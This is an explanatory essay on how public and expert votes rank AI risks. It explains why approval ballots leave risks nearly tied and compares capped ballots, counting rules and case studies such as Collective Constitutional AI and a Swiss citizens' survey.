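# Ranking AI risks by public vote when approval ballots come out nearly tied

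## What a vote on AI risks is meant to decide

Governments, artificial intelligence (AI) companies and research groups sometimes ask members of the public to vote on which AI risks matter most. They want an order of priority because they can't work on every risk at once. A regulator has a fixed number of inspectors, a laboratory has only so many safety researchers, and a summit lasts a few days. Lists of risks can be long. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks, from fraud and loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons.

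*Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that trying to remove every risk can waste scarce resources. It advises organisations to give the most urgent attention to the risks they judge highest, which means others have to wait. A public vote lets more people take part in that judgement.

Approval ballots, the simplest kind of vote, often fail to rank AI risks. Participants can endorse as many risks as they like, so almost everyone endorses almost everything and the risks finish nearly tied. Other ballots make people choose between risks, compare them, or divide a limited number of points among them. These ballots differ in how much of a usable ranking they produce and in what that ranking means.

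### Stakeholders and participatory alignment

"Stakeholder" has a very wide meaning in AI policy. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, uses the word for every organisation or person involved in AI systems or affected by them, directly or indirectly. The company that builds a hiring program is a stakeholder, and so is the applicant whose CV the program sorts without her knowledge. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, also include everyone affected, which often means the public at large. They add that some groups may deserve more weight than others, depending on the decision, and that people should set those weights democratically too.

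A promise of "stakeholder input" doesn't specify who gets to vote. A random sample of citizens, a panel of engineers and a meeting of trade unionists would all qualify as stakeholders, and they might well produce different lists of risks.

Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Participatory alignment gives people outside the developer a say in what that behaviour should be. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tried it in a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes how a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI system to follow. Anthropic merged the duplicates, reworded the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. It later used one of the principles to train a released model. A vote on risks could come earlier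 in such a process, for example by deciding which harms a laboratory tests for first.

In *Voices in the Loop* (2026), a survey of participatory AI projects, the key criterion for calling a project participatory is a decision point where stakeholders' input can change the outcome; asking for their views is not enough. International bodies have few such decision points. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies calls for "docking points" where the results of public deliberation can enter global talks. Davies sees openings in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meeting is scheduled for July 2026, and in the 2027 AI summit in Geneva.

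Even where a vote has a docking point, meaning a formal link to a decision, organisers differ in how much power they give away. Ovadya and colleagues arrange the possibilities on a scale. Near the bottom, an organiser hears the result and then decides for itself. Further up, the result takes effect unless the organiser uses a veto procedure fixed in advance, and above that the result is binding. A near-tie in a binding vote means that a handful of ballots, or chance, decides the outcome. In an advisory vote, it lets the organiser pick whichever of the leading risks it prefers and truthfully cite overwhelming public support. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a study of how cities govern AI in public space, describes the wider problem of organisations using community input selectively while keeping control of the agenda.

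### Severity, concern and priority

People who run these votes tend to treat three questions as one: how bad a risk is, how worried people are about it, and what someone should act on first.

The severity of a risk depends on facts about the world. NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do, so a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance can come out equal. Concern is how worried people are, which a poll can measure directly. Priority is a judgment about where to use money, staff or time, and it depends on how much good an action would do for the resources it uses, which severity and concern leave out.

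A less severe risk can deserve higher priority. Suppose one risk threatens 100 units of harm and another threatens 20, and a given budget could remove either 2% of the larger risk or half of the smaller one. The money would prevent 2 units of harm if spent on the larger risk and 10 if spent on the smaller, so a decision-maker who cares only about reducing harm should start with the smaller risk.

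In 1986 and 1987, about 75 managers and staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared 31 environmental problems. They assessed each problem's risk of causing cancer, other illness, ecological damage and losses to general welfare, counting only the risk that remained after existing controls. According to EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), a later review by the agency's science advisers, the problems that staff judged most serious did not necessarily get the most aggressive action. Congress and the agency were paying most attention to the problems the public thought most dangerous. According to the encyclopedia entry *Comparative Risk*, the staff ranked indoor air pollution and global warming fairly high and hazardous waste sites fairly low, while the public ranked them the other way round in opinion polls.

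In a 1987 interview with the EPA Journal, Lee Thomas, who ran the agency at the time, pointed out that the public gives great weight to whether a risk is voluntary, familiar or fairly shared, and that the staff comparison had left these qualities out. Some of the gap between the public and the staff therefore came from people answering a different question rather than from mistakes about the risks. The staff ranking also rested on incomplete data and new methods of comparison, so it was not a firm standard for judging the public's answers.

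Neither list was a plan of action. EPA's *Report of the Cancer Work Group* (1987) warned against reading its ranking of cancer risks as a list of priorities for regulation. Thomas said that budgets also had to reflect the law, costs and the available technology. In 1990, the science advisers' first recommendation was that the agency focus its efforts where it could reduce risk the most, which need not be where the risk is largest. Current work on AI also leaves this gap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask their experts how tractable each risk is, so their ranking reflects perceived danger.

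The wording on the ballot determines which of the questions people answer, and small changes to it can reverse the result. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*. In September 2009, they randomly divided about 900 American adults into four groups and gave each group a different version of a standard polling question, which people answered in their own words.

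| What respondents had to name | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem for the country today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem for the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem for the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious future problem for the world if nobody acts to stop it | 10% | 25% |

Respondents were randomly assigned to a version, so the wording must account for nearly all of the difference. A telephone survey two months later, using only the first and last versions, produced much the same reversal. None of the four rows of answers shows the public's "real" priority. The last version has people judge how serious a problem would be if nothing were done about it. Someone who expects governments to deal with climate change anyway could name it in answer to that version and name the economy in answer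 to the first.

Changing the word used in the question does not solve the problem either. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, looked at surveys that ask for the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem". They found that the answers still mostly followed how bad conditions seemed, and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive". An organiser who asks "Which of these AI risks concern you?" and publishes the answers as "the public's priorities for regulation" is drawing a conclusion the ballot does not support.

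### Ballot format and aggregation rule

Every vote has a ballot format and an aggregation rule. The ballot format is what each participant fills in, which can be ticks, a ranking, points, choices between two items, or a budget. The aggregation rule turns all the ballots into one result. Researchers who study public votes on city budgets sometimes borrow software terms for these two parts, and *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) calls them the frontend and the backend.

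Organisers usually think hard about the ballot and take the counting for granted. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* shows why that is a mistake. In it, 21 voters each rank four candidates. With AI risks in place of the candidates, the ballots look like this:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Job loss | Cyberattacks | Disinformation | Privacy loss |
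| 5 | Job loss | Disinformation | Cyberattacks | Privacy loss |
| 7 | Cyberattacks | Privacy loss | Disinformation | Job loss |
| 6 | Disinformation | Cyberattacks | Privacy loss | Job loss |

Job loss wins if only first places count, with 8 against 7 for cyberattacks and 6 for disinformation, even though 13 of the 21 voters put it last. Disinformation wins if the risks are compared two at a time, beating job loss by 13 to 8, cyberattacks by 11 to 10 and privacy loss by 14 to 7. Cyberattacks win under the Borda count, which gives 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third. They get 44 points, against 38 for disinformation, 24 for job loss and 20 for privacy loss.

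The same ballots put three different risks first, depending on the counting rule. Borda and Condorcet argued over the last two rules in eighteenth-century France, and theorists still disagree about which to use. A headline such as "public names cyberattacks as top AI risk" therefore means little until the organisers say how they counted the ballots.

Ballots also differ in the kind of information they collect. A ranking gives ordinal information, which is only the order of the options. Two people may both rank cyberattacks above privacy loss, one by tossing a coin and the other out of dread, and their rankings will be identical. Cardinal information, such as a score out of ten, also records how strongly a participant feels about a choice, which is called preference intensity. Borda points contain only ordinal information, even though they look like scores, because they are calculated from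 rank positions alone. The step from first to second is worth one point whether the voter saw a large difference between the two options or hardly any.

Scores on cardinal ballots are hard to compare between people, because one person's eight may be another's six. A tick on an approval ballot gives very little information about either the order of the risks or the size of the differences between them. It only places a risk above the participant's private threshold, and a participant who ticks all 24 risks has given no order among them.

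Five families of ballot recur in work on this problem:

- In **approval voting**, each participant endorses as many items as they like, and the organisers order the items by number of endorsements.
- **Limited choice**, also known as k-approval, works the same way except that nobody may tick more than a fixed number k of items, such as three.
- **Quadratic voting** gives each participant a fixed budget of credits. Casting v votes on one item costs v² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9.
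- In **pairwise comparison**, participants see two items at a time and pick one, as 1,000 Americans did with AI concerns in a 2023 exercise with OpenAI. A statistical rule then combines the picks into a ranking.
- **Participatory budgeting** puts measures with costs on the ballot in place of risks. Participants vote on the measures, and a rule selects a set that fits a fixed budget.

### Four tests of a result

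Whichever ballot the organisers choose, they can put the same four tests to what comes back.

Discrimination is a ballot's ability to separate items by more than chance would. Suppose 100 randomly chosen people vote and 85 endorse a risk. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 7 percentage points either way. If the next risk has 82 endorsements, another 100 voters could easily reverse the order. With 10,000 voters, the margin shrinks to about 0.7 points, but even a real one-point gap may be too small to justify moving staff from one risk to another.

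That formula can't guarantee a repeatable result, because it assumes a random sample and most consultations rely on whoever turns up. The direct way to check repeatability is to run the ballot again with different people. In *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023) studied a related problem by having 1,800 participants vote in four experimental budget elections. The winning projects depended heavily on turnout under one common aggregation rule but hardly changed under another, even when most people didn't vote. Stability therefore depends partly on how votes are counted, and organisers can improve it without recruiting more voters.

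A result can pass both tests and still be useless. If every participant sees the risks in the same order and tires halfway down, the risks at the top of the list will win clearly and win again in the next sample. Relevance is whether participants answered the question that the decision-maker has to settle. A laboratory choosing which safety measure to pay for needs people's views on measures, which even a flawless ranking of risks will not provide.

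Usability covers whether participants can finish the ballot and whether they accept it as a fair way to decide. More usable ballots tend to discriminate less between items. Ranking every item would give a full order from each voter, but *Participatory Budgeting* (2020), a review of models for such votes, notes that ranking as many as 20 projects is tiresome enough to lower turnout or lead people to choose poorly. A list of 24 AI risks is even longer. Cities mostly use simpler ballots to avoid this burden. Fairstein and colleagues found in their experiment that k-approval gave voters the best experience, but a voter who ticks three of 24 items gives no order for the other 21.

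## Why approval votes leave AI risks nearly tied

An approval ballot on 24 AI risks amounts to 24 separate yes-or-no questions. A participant can tick any number of risks without ranking them or saying how strongly they feel about each.

The idea for approval voting came from elections in which similar candidates split the vote. In his article *Approval Voting*, Robert Weber recalls proposing the method as a graduate student after two such elections in New York State, in 1970 and 1971. The 1970 election is also the leading example in Brams and Fishburn's *Approval Voting* (1978), the paper that set out the case for the method. James Buckley, a conservative, won a US Senate seat with 39% of the vote because two more liberal candidates, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, took 37% and 24%. Brams and Fishburn cite an estimate that under approval voting Goodell, who came last, would have won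 with approval from about 59% of voters, against about 55% for each of the others.

Lists of risks need the same protection, because they often contain overlapping entries such as deepfakes and disinformation. If each person had one vote, people worried about false information would split their support between the two. On an approval ballot they can tick both, so neither entry takes support from the other. The method is also quick and cheap. Weber notes that most voting machines needed no special modification for it, and that professional societies with more than 400,000 members in total elected their officers this way.

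Brams and Fishburn also proved that under approval voting, a voter who sorts the candidates into only two classes, acceptable and unacceptable, does best by voting honestly. That voter's only best ballot is to tick all the acceptable candidates, whatever polls show about other people's intentions. Among single-ballot systems without rankings, only approval voting gives every such voter that guarantee. A voter who sees three or more levels of merit has the harder task of deciding how far down to tick.

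In an election, ticking a second favourite may help that candidate beat the voter's favourite, so voters have a reason to limit how many names they tick. Brams and Fishburn describe a test from the 1976 presidential primaries, in which 225 Pennsylvania voters filled in sample ballots listing eight Democrats and eight Republicans. Of those who voted, 72% ticked two, three or four names.

### Why nearly every risk gets a tick

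People voting on AI risks have much less reason to stop ticking boxes. There is usually no single winner, so ticking privacy loss doesn't seem to hurt the ranking of cyberattacks. Voters are unlikely to notice that once they tick both, their ballot no longer separates the two risks. Brams and Fishburn point out that voting for every candidate has the same effect on the result as abstaining.

Suppose 90 of 100 participants tick all 24 risks and the other 10 tick only a few. The 90 add the same number to every total, so the 10 decide the order. Every risk would still have at least 90% approval, so the ranking would seem to reflect the views of nearly all participants.

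The wording of the question affects where people set their thresholds. In Weber's model, sincere voters who don't know how others will vote tick every candidate they consider better than the average candidate on the ballot. If people treated risks that way, nobody who saw any difference between the risks would tick the whole list. But organisers tend to ask whether a risk is important or worrying. This sets an absolute standard, which every risk on the list can meet.

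Even when people do stop partway, the stopping point can decide the winner. Imagine 100 people and three risks. Sixty people worry most about cyberattacks, then job loss, then privacy loss. The other 40 worry most about job loss, then privacy loss, then cyberattacks. Their opinions stay fixed, and only the number of ticks changes:

| How far down everyone ticks | Cyberattacks | Job loss | Privacy loss |
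|---|---|---|---|
| First choice only | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| First two choices | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| All three | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Cyberattacks win in the first row, job loss wins in the second, and the third is a tie. All of these ballots are sincere, since nobody ticks a risk while leaving out one they consider worse. In *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems*, Saari and Newenhizen (1988) proved that in some cases the same sincere voters can produce every possible result.

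Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988), in *The responsiveness of approval voting*, replied that this flexibility is a virtue. A voter who sees a large gap between their second and third choices can approve only the first two, so the ballot records some preference intensity that a plain ranking would miss. This is a fair defence when voters approve only part of the list. It doesn't help when they approve everything on it, because their preferences among the items, however strong, then don't affect the count.

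Broad wording makes near ties more likely. "Loss of privacy" ranges from targeted advertising to police face recognition, so almost anyone can find something in it to worry about. Two people may tick it with different harms in mind.

Replacing ticks with another kind of answer doesn't fix the problem if people still judge each item separately. In an agree/disagree vote, people can agree with every statement. A concern scale from 1 to 5 leaves more room for differences, but participants can still give every risk a 4 or a 5.

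### How little a near-unanimous answer reveals

Information theory gives a way to measure the loss. One bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. If a share p of people answer yes, the average information in one answer is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

A yes-or-no answer provides the most information, 1 bit, when half the people say yes. When 97% say yes, almost any participant's answer is easy to guess in advance, so reading it adds little.

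| Share answering yes | Bits per answer | Most that 24 such answers can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 24 bits |
| 85% | 0.61 | 14.6 bits |
| 90% | 0.47 | 11.3 bits |
| 97% | 0.19 | 4.7 bits |

For comparison, a complete ranking of 24 risks can carry up to 79 bits, because there are about 6 × 10²³ possible orders. These figures are upper limits and don't measure how useful the answers are. If people answered by tossing coins, each answer would carry a full bit, but nobody would learn anything about AI. A low limit still matters, because no aggregation rule can recover differences that participants never recorded.

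The sample size needed to separate two popular risks is also large. Suppose true support is 90% for one risk and 92% for another, and each person's two answers are independent. For a two-point gap to reach the usual 5% significance level, the number of voters has to be about

1.96² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.08) / 0.02² ≈ 1,570.

Even then, the organisers would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference, because the gap in any one sample varies around the true gap. They would need about 3,200 voters for an 80% chance.

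But answers on the same ballot are rarely independent. Generous participants tick both risks and strict ones may tick neither, so only those who tick exactly one of the two affect the gap. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.5, the number of voters needed falls from 1,570 to about 790. If everyone who ticks the less popular risk also ticks the more popular one, about 190 voters are enough. If everyone ticks at least one of the two, the figure rises to just over 1,700. Organisers can work out which case they are in only if they keep the individual ballots, since the totals can't be used to work out who ticked what.

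A list of 24 risks contains 276 pairs. If the public endorsed all 24 equally and an analyst tested every pair at the 5% level, about 14 pairs would show a significant difference by chance. An organiser who looks for significant gaps will therefore probably find some.

### Three consultations with crowded results

In 2026, 61 people at a conference on AI and community care in Oxford voted on 20 short statements. They used Polis, an online platform where participants agree, disagree or pass on each statement and can add their own. According to the Civic AI Conference's *Community Voices on AI* (2026), they cast 551 votes, or about 28 per statement, and reached broad consensus on 14 of the 20. The most agreement, 97%, was that government services should always give people a way to contact a human being. Teaching children to question AI and telling people when AI helps make decisions about them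 each got 93%. Using AI in care homes to free up staff time, not to replace human contact, got 91%.

With 28 votes per statement, one vote equals 3.6 percentage points, so roughly one person separates first place from second. Even if the voters had been a random sample, 26 agreements out of 28 would be compatible with true support anywhere between about 77% and 98%. That range includes 13 of the 14 consensus statements. These voters agreed with nearly everything on the list, but the order within it is mostly noise.

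In the Oxford vote, 79% agreed with a statement that anyone put out of work by AI should get real help finding another job, not only advice. Voters split evenly, 43% to 43%, on a statement that companies should not be allowed to replace workers with AI unless they help them find new roles. The gap in agreement is too large to be due to chance, even with so few votes. The second statement specifies who must act and what they may not do, while the first lets each voter imagine a painless form of help.

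A far larger vote produced a similar crowd at the top. In the autumn of 2024, the French civic platform Make.org and its partners invited the public to propose and vote on ideas ahead of the AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The results page, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), reports 11,661 participants, 649 proposals and 121,325 votes. Four leading themes finished close together:

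| Theme | Agree | Marked "favourite" |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the expansion of AI and define its role in society | 86% | 21% |
| Harmonise ethics and global governance | 85% | 19% |
| Use AI to safeguard democracies | 84% | 20% |
| Strengthen legal frameworks | 81% | 19% |

The number of participants makes these figures look more reliable than they are. The average participant voted on about ten of the 649 proposals, and the average proposal received about 187 votes. The organisers also built the themes from the most popular proposals, so the averages were likely to be high and similar. Results for the "favourite" label, which might have separated the themes by strength of feeling, were just as close.

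*Consultations ahead of the AI Summit* (2024), the organisers' announcement of the results, lists five priority areas for the summit's agenda: global governance, shared safety standards, AI education, environmental sustainability and AI for public-interest problems. The organisers drew these from the public vote and contributions from more than 200 experts. Someone had to group the proposals and decide what each group called for. When approval figures are this close, those decisions can affect the final list more than the votes do.

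*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the project mentioned earlier, in which Anthropic trained a language model on principles from the public. The researchers had to turn agree votes into instructions the model could follow. The 1,002 participants submitted 1,127 statements on Polis, such as "AI should be respectful". The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they could not use in training, which left 275. Participants cast 38,252 votes in all.

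The researchers did not simply count agreements. Software first sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. Each statement's score, called group-aware consensus, was then the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other:

score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B).

Multiplying the two groups' approval rates penalises a statement that one group dislikes. Group A had 708 members and group B had 386, so if all of A and half of B agreed with a statement, its overall approval would be about 82% but its score only 0.50. A statement with 82% approval in both groups would score 0.67.

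Agreement was so common that the researchers had no natural cut-off for choosing statements. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, the written list of principles used to train its Claude models. They then added public statements, starting with the highest-scoring, until their list also contained 95 ideas. They hoped that a public list of similar length and density would work with the existing training method. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, which a statement reaches when about 85% of each group agrees with it. The median score was 0.70, so the cut-off was just above the middle of the list. It would have been different if Anthropic's constitution had contained 80 or 110 ideas, even with the same votes.

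The researchers then merged similar statements by hand and rewrote each as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final constitution had 75 principles. One is to choose the response less likely to threaten humanity, and another is to choose the response that is "more convenient". Huang and colleagues considered giving better-supported principles more weight in training but did not, and they acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

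The cut-off also removed some statements on which the public disagreed. One put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the two groups to be used in training the model. That may be acceptable for general rules of behaviour. The resulting model matched a comparison model, trained on Anthropic's own constitution, in tests of language and mathematics, and it showed less social bias in all nine areas of a standard test. But a laboratory would have learned much less from these votes about which harm to work on first.

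### When the tie may be real

People may endorse everything because they want a minimum standard everywhere. If so, a near-tie reflects their view accurately. *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. The AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, bans some systems, sets mandatory requirements for others it classes as high-risk, and leaves the rest mostly to voluntary codes. The researchers chose 48 systems from across these three levels and analysed answers from 1,413 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States.

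Each participant read about four of the systems, selected at random. They rated each system's risk to 13 rights and values, including health, equality and democracy, on a scale from 0 to 6. For each system, they also chose between banning it, regulating it "in some way" and not regulating it.

Average risk ratings ran from 2.57 for the environment to 3.76 for personal data, where 3 meant moderate risk. The systems that the Act bans and those it leaves mostly alone differed by less than one point on all 13 measures. Most people wanted systems at all three levels regulated but not banned, whether the system summarised books or inferred students' emotions in class. Even for the systems that the Act bans, support for a ban peaked at only about one participant in four.

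Lima and colleagues suggest that people may support minimum standards for all AI systems, and an earlier result they cite is consistent with this. In the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI, 55% of business responses agreed with limiting mandatory requirements to high-risk systems, compared with 39% of citizens. The question was directly about whether rules should apply widely, but only 406 citizens responded, and they were volunteers.

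The researchers also give less flattering explanations. People may not be able to tell the risks of different systems apart. The descriptions were abstract, so participants may have pictured several uses of each system and rated it cautiously. The answer "regulated in some way" could mean anything from a warning label to a licence. Because people rated four systems one at a time, nobody had to say which one a regulator should deal with first.

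People's ratings did separate the systems, but only slightly. On 12 of the 13 measures, ratings differed across the three levels of the Act by more than chance would explain, and the systems that the law bans generally scored higher than those it leaves alone. The study gives reasonable support to a lawmaker who wants basic rules for every AI system, but little help to an inspectorate that can visit only three companies this year, because agreeing that all 48 systems need rules doesn't determine which to inspect first.

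A ballot with every box ticked raises the same doubt. In *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting*, Allouche, Lang and Yger (2021) treat such a ballot as a sign of ignorance. They study questions with one correct answer, such as which language a speaker is using. A person who ticks only Arabic and Hebrew probably knows more than one who also ticks Persian and Turkish, so the researchers give shorter ballots more weight. One of their rules counts each tick as 1 divided by the number of ticks on the ballot. On three image-labelling datasets, rules based on this idea did better than ordinary approval voting.

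Organisers could apply that rule to a risk vote without changing the ballot, and it would spread the totals out. A person who ticked two risks would give half a point to each, while a person who ticked all 24 would give about 0.04 to each. But a risk vote has no answer key, and someone who ticks everything may have thought hard and concluded that every risk needs attention. The rule would then give that person less influence because of their opinion, which is difficult to defend in a public vote. Ballots with every risk ticked would also still not show how the voter would order the risks.

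### What approval votes can still settle

Approval votes work much better for deciding which items have enough support to stay on a list than for ranking them. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study how a society might decide which options are acceptable when any number of them can pass. The simplest rule sets a threshold, such as 50% or 90% of voters, and passes every option that at least that share approves. They prove that only threshold rules judge each option independently of the others while treating all voters alike, treating equivalent options alike, and never rejecting an option because it gained an approval. It doesn't matter here if every option passes, because the rule doesn't need to rank them.

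The three consultations did screen out unpopular ideas. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI showed little enthusiasm for an AI that has emotions or serves as an ordained minister. In the Make.org vote, 59% disagreed with bringing AI management tools into hospitals quickly to save money, and 28% agreed. In a longer process, an organiser can drop such items with some confidence and hold a shorter second ballot on the rest.

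Approval-style votes can also expose disagreement, provided that people can say no as well as yes. A blank box on a tick-only ballot could mean opposition, indifference or a skipped line. The Oxford vote kept these apart, and some of its least popular statements turned out to be unpopular in different ways:

| Statement in the Oxford vote | Agree | Disagree | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down on AI until we understand its effects on people better | 64% | 24% | 12% |
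| No replacing workers with AI unless companies help them find new roles | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| New AI data centres will create good local jobs | 39% | 25% | 36% |
| AI in schools helps struggling students more than it harms learning | 25% | 47% | 28% |

Participants split evenly on the statement about replacing workers. They were mainly unsure about the one on data centres, so better information might change that result. A clear majority supported slowing down AI, but there was also real opposition, and support ranged from 31% to 100% between opinion groups, which the average doesn't show. People were similarly divided on stronger versions of the idea in the Make.org vote, where 49% agreed and 39% disagreed that we need to stop using AI, and an outright ban split them 44% to 38%.

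However, an approval total doesn't show what kind of opposition an item faces. Dong and colleagues point out that an option can get the same score whether the people who disapprove are scattered voters with mild objections and little else in common, or a cohesive minority who all rank it near the bottom. If 24% of participants oppose slowing AI down, a policymaker would want to know which kind of opposition this is before acting on the 64% who support it.

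## Limiting how many risks a person may choose

The smallest fix for an approval ballot is limited choice, which lets each participant tick at most k risks. If the cap is three on a list of 24, someone who has already ticked cyberattacks, job loss and privacy loss can add deepfakes only by removing one of those.

The cap also fixes the average result if everyone uses all their ticks. With k ticks each and a list of m items, the average item gets a share of k/m, which is 12.5% for three ticks and 24 risks. Every item would get roughly this share if people ticked at random, so organisers can use it as a baseline. A risk that 25% of people tick has twice the support that random ticking would produce. At most three risks can reach 100%, whereas on an ordinary approval ballot all 24 can.

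Limiting how many risks people may choose can't produce a ranking if they have no shared priorities. If participants' favourites are spread evenly over the list, every risk will finish near 12.5%. The organisers will still have a tie, but they will have learned that people's priorities differ, which they couldn't learn from a tie at 90% approval.

### How many ticks to allow

As on an approval ballot, only people who tick exactly one of two risks help to separate them. If each person may tick only one of 24 risks, few will tick either of the two, and if each may tick 23, nearly everyone will tick both. The best cap is somewhere in between, and *Who is in Your Top Three?* (Garg, Gelauff and colleagues, 2019) shows how to find it.

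Suppose a share a of voters tick risk A but not risk B, and a smaller share b tick B but not A. The chance that N voters put the two in the wrong order is then at most

e^(−rN), where r = −ln(1 − (√a − √b)²).

If a is 6% and b is 4%, the formula guarantees only that the chance of error after 400 voters is below about 45%. If a higher cap raises a to 20% and b to 10%, this upper bound falls to about 0.1%.

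The difference can be as large in real votes. Garg and colleagues used ranked ballots from a 2016 vote on Boston's city budget to calculate what would have happened if voters had only ticked their favourites. A sample of 400 voters picked the eventual winner 80% of the time with one tick each and 99.9% of the time with two. Many voters ranked the winner second or third, and a single tick could not record that support.

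The best cap also depends on how much voters agree. In simulations where each voter's ranking was a slightly scrambled copy of one true order, the best cap equalled the number of winners. With heavy scrambling, it was about half the list, even for choosing a single winner. Real elections looked more like the heavily scrambled simulations. To pick about four winners from more than ten options, Garg and colleagues suggest letting each voter tick around six. The cities they worked with typically allowed four or five ticks, although those cities might fund six to ten projects out of 15 to 20.

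For 24 AI risks, a cap of half the list would allow 12 ticks, which is probably too many. The calculations assume that people rank their twelfth choice as clearly as their first, and that every cap would produce the same winners if enough people voted. No election in the data strictly met the second condition, but neighbouring caps came close. On average, 92% of the top four under a one-tick cap were also in the top four under a two-tick cap.

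Giving every voter the same cap is a poor way to recover a complete ranking, because it tends to leave either the top two items or the bottom two hard to tell apart. Garg and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which giving voters different caps, chosen at random, recovered a full ranking from far fewer voters. An organiser could do this easily online, though the results would be harder to explain to the public.

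### What disappears below the cut-off

Suppose every participant ranks privacy loss fourth, but they disagree about the top three. If each person may tick only three risks, privacy loss gets no ticks and finishes last, but if they may tick four, everyone ticks it and it wins. Real opinions are less uniform, but a low cap still favours risks that some people put at the top over risks that nearly everyone takes seriously. A regulator looking for a priority that most people would support could easily miss it. Under a cap of three, a risk that everyone ranks fourth also gets the same total as one that everyone ranks last.

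A limit also brings back vote splitting, the problem approval voting was meant to solve, because people with only three ticks may not want to use two on overlapping entries such as deepfakes and disinformation.

### A Swiss survey that asked about concern and priorities

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a survey with one question that limits how many options a person may choose and one that doesn't. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, invited 7,000 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland to take the survey before it convened an assembly of 40 citizens. About 10% (734 people) responded.

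Respondents first rated how concerned they were about six problems, and at least half were very or extremely concerned about each one. The shares were 81% for malicious uses such as hacking, 77% for deepfakes and disinformation, 65% for loss of privacy, 63% for AI that becomes too powerful or uncontrollable, 59% for job losses and 50% for biased decisions.

Respondents also chose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy from a list of six. Privacy and personal data came first with 36.4% of all ticks, followed by ethical guidelines and transparency (21.8%), preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI (21.3%), protecting workers from unemployment (9.1%), economic considerations (6.2%) and equal access (5.2%). The EPFL AI Center also reports that 68% of respondents chose privacy, which implies an average of about 1.87 ticks per person. Multiplying the other shares by 1.87 gives the approximate percentage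 of respondents who chose each priority.

Three topics appeared in some form on both lists:

| Topic | Very or extremely concerned | Chose it as a policy priority |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 65% | 68% |
| Uncontrolled AI | 63% | about 40% |
| Jobs | 59% | about 17% |

The three are within six points of each other on concern and about 51 points apart as priorities. The wider gap is encouraging for organisers who want a clear order, but the comparison isn't a clean test of the cap. The second question was about government policy, and someone who fears for their job may not expect AI policy to save it. The lists also differed, and the two greatest concerns, hacking and deepfakes, had no policy option of their own. A proper test would give two randomly chosen groups the same question and list, with a cap for only one group.

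Even the capped question left a near tie in the middle of the ranking, where ethics and transparency finished ahead of uncontrolled AI by only about seven ticks out of some 1,370. An issue could also have broad support and still get a low share. Although 90% of respondents agreed that AI systems should always tell people they are dealing with a machine, only about 41% made ethics and transparency one of their priorities.

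Larger samples don't remove such ties. In late 2025, Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans for their top three hopes for AI. Curing diseases came first with 48% and helping people with disabilities second with 36%. Technological progress and making life easier tied for third at 23%. With that many respondents, the usual margin of error is under half a percentage point, so the public probably values these two about equally.

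### What 272 experts chose

The expert study by Saeri and colleagues also combined ratings with a capped question. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and can revise their own. The panel came from 37 countries and completed three rounds between September and November 2025.

Each expert rated severity by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts rated only risks in their own fields, once assuming that organisations took no new measures against AI risks and once assuming that they took pragmatic ones.

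For the capped question, every expert saw all 24 risks and could choose, without ranking, up to three that most concerned them. The researchers decided against a full ranking because it would be tiring and unreliable near the bottom. Participants in a six-expert pilot also found it artificial to rank beyond the top few.

These are the five most severe risks if no new measures are taken:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | Experts in the field | Chose it as a top concern |
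|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 120 | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 68 | outside top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 84 | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 80 | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 71 | outside top five |

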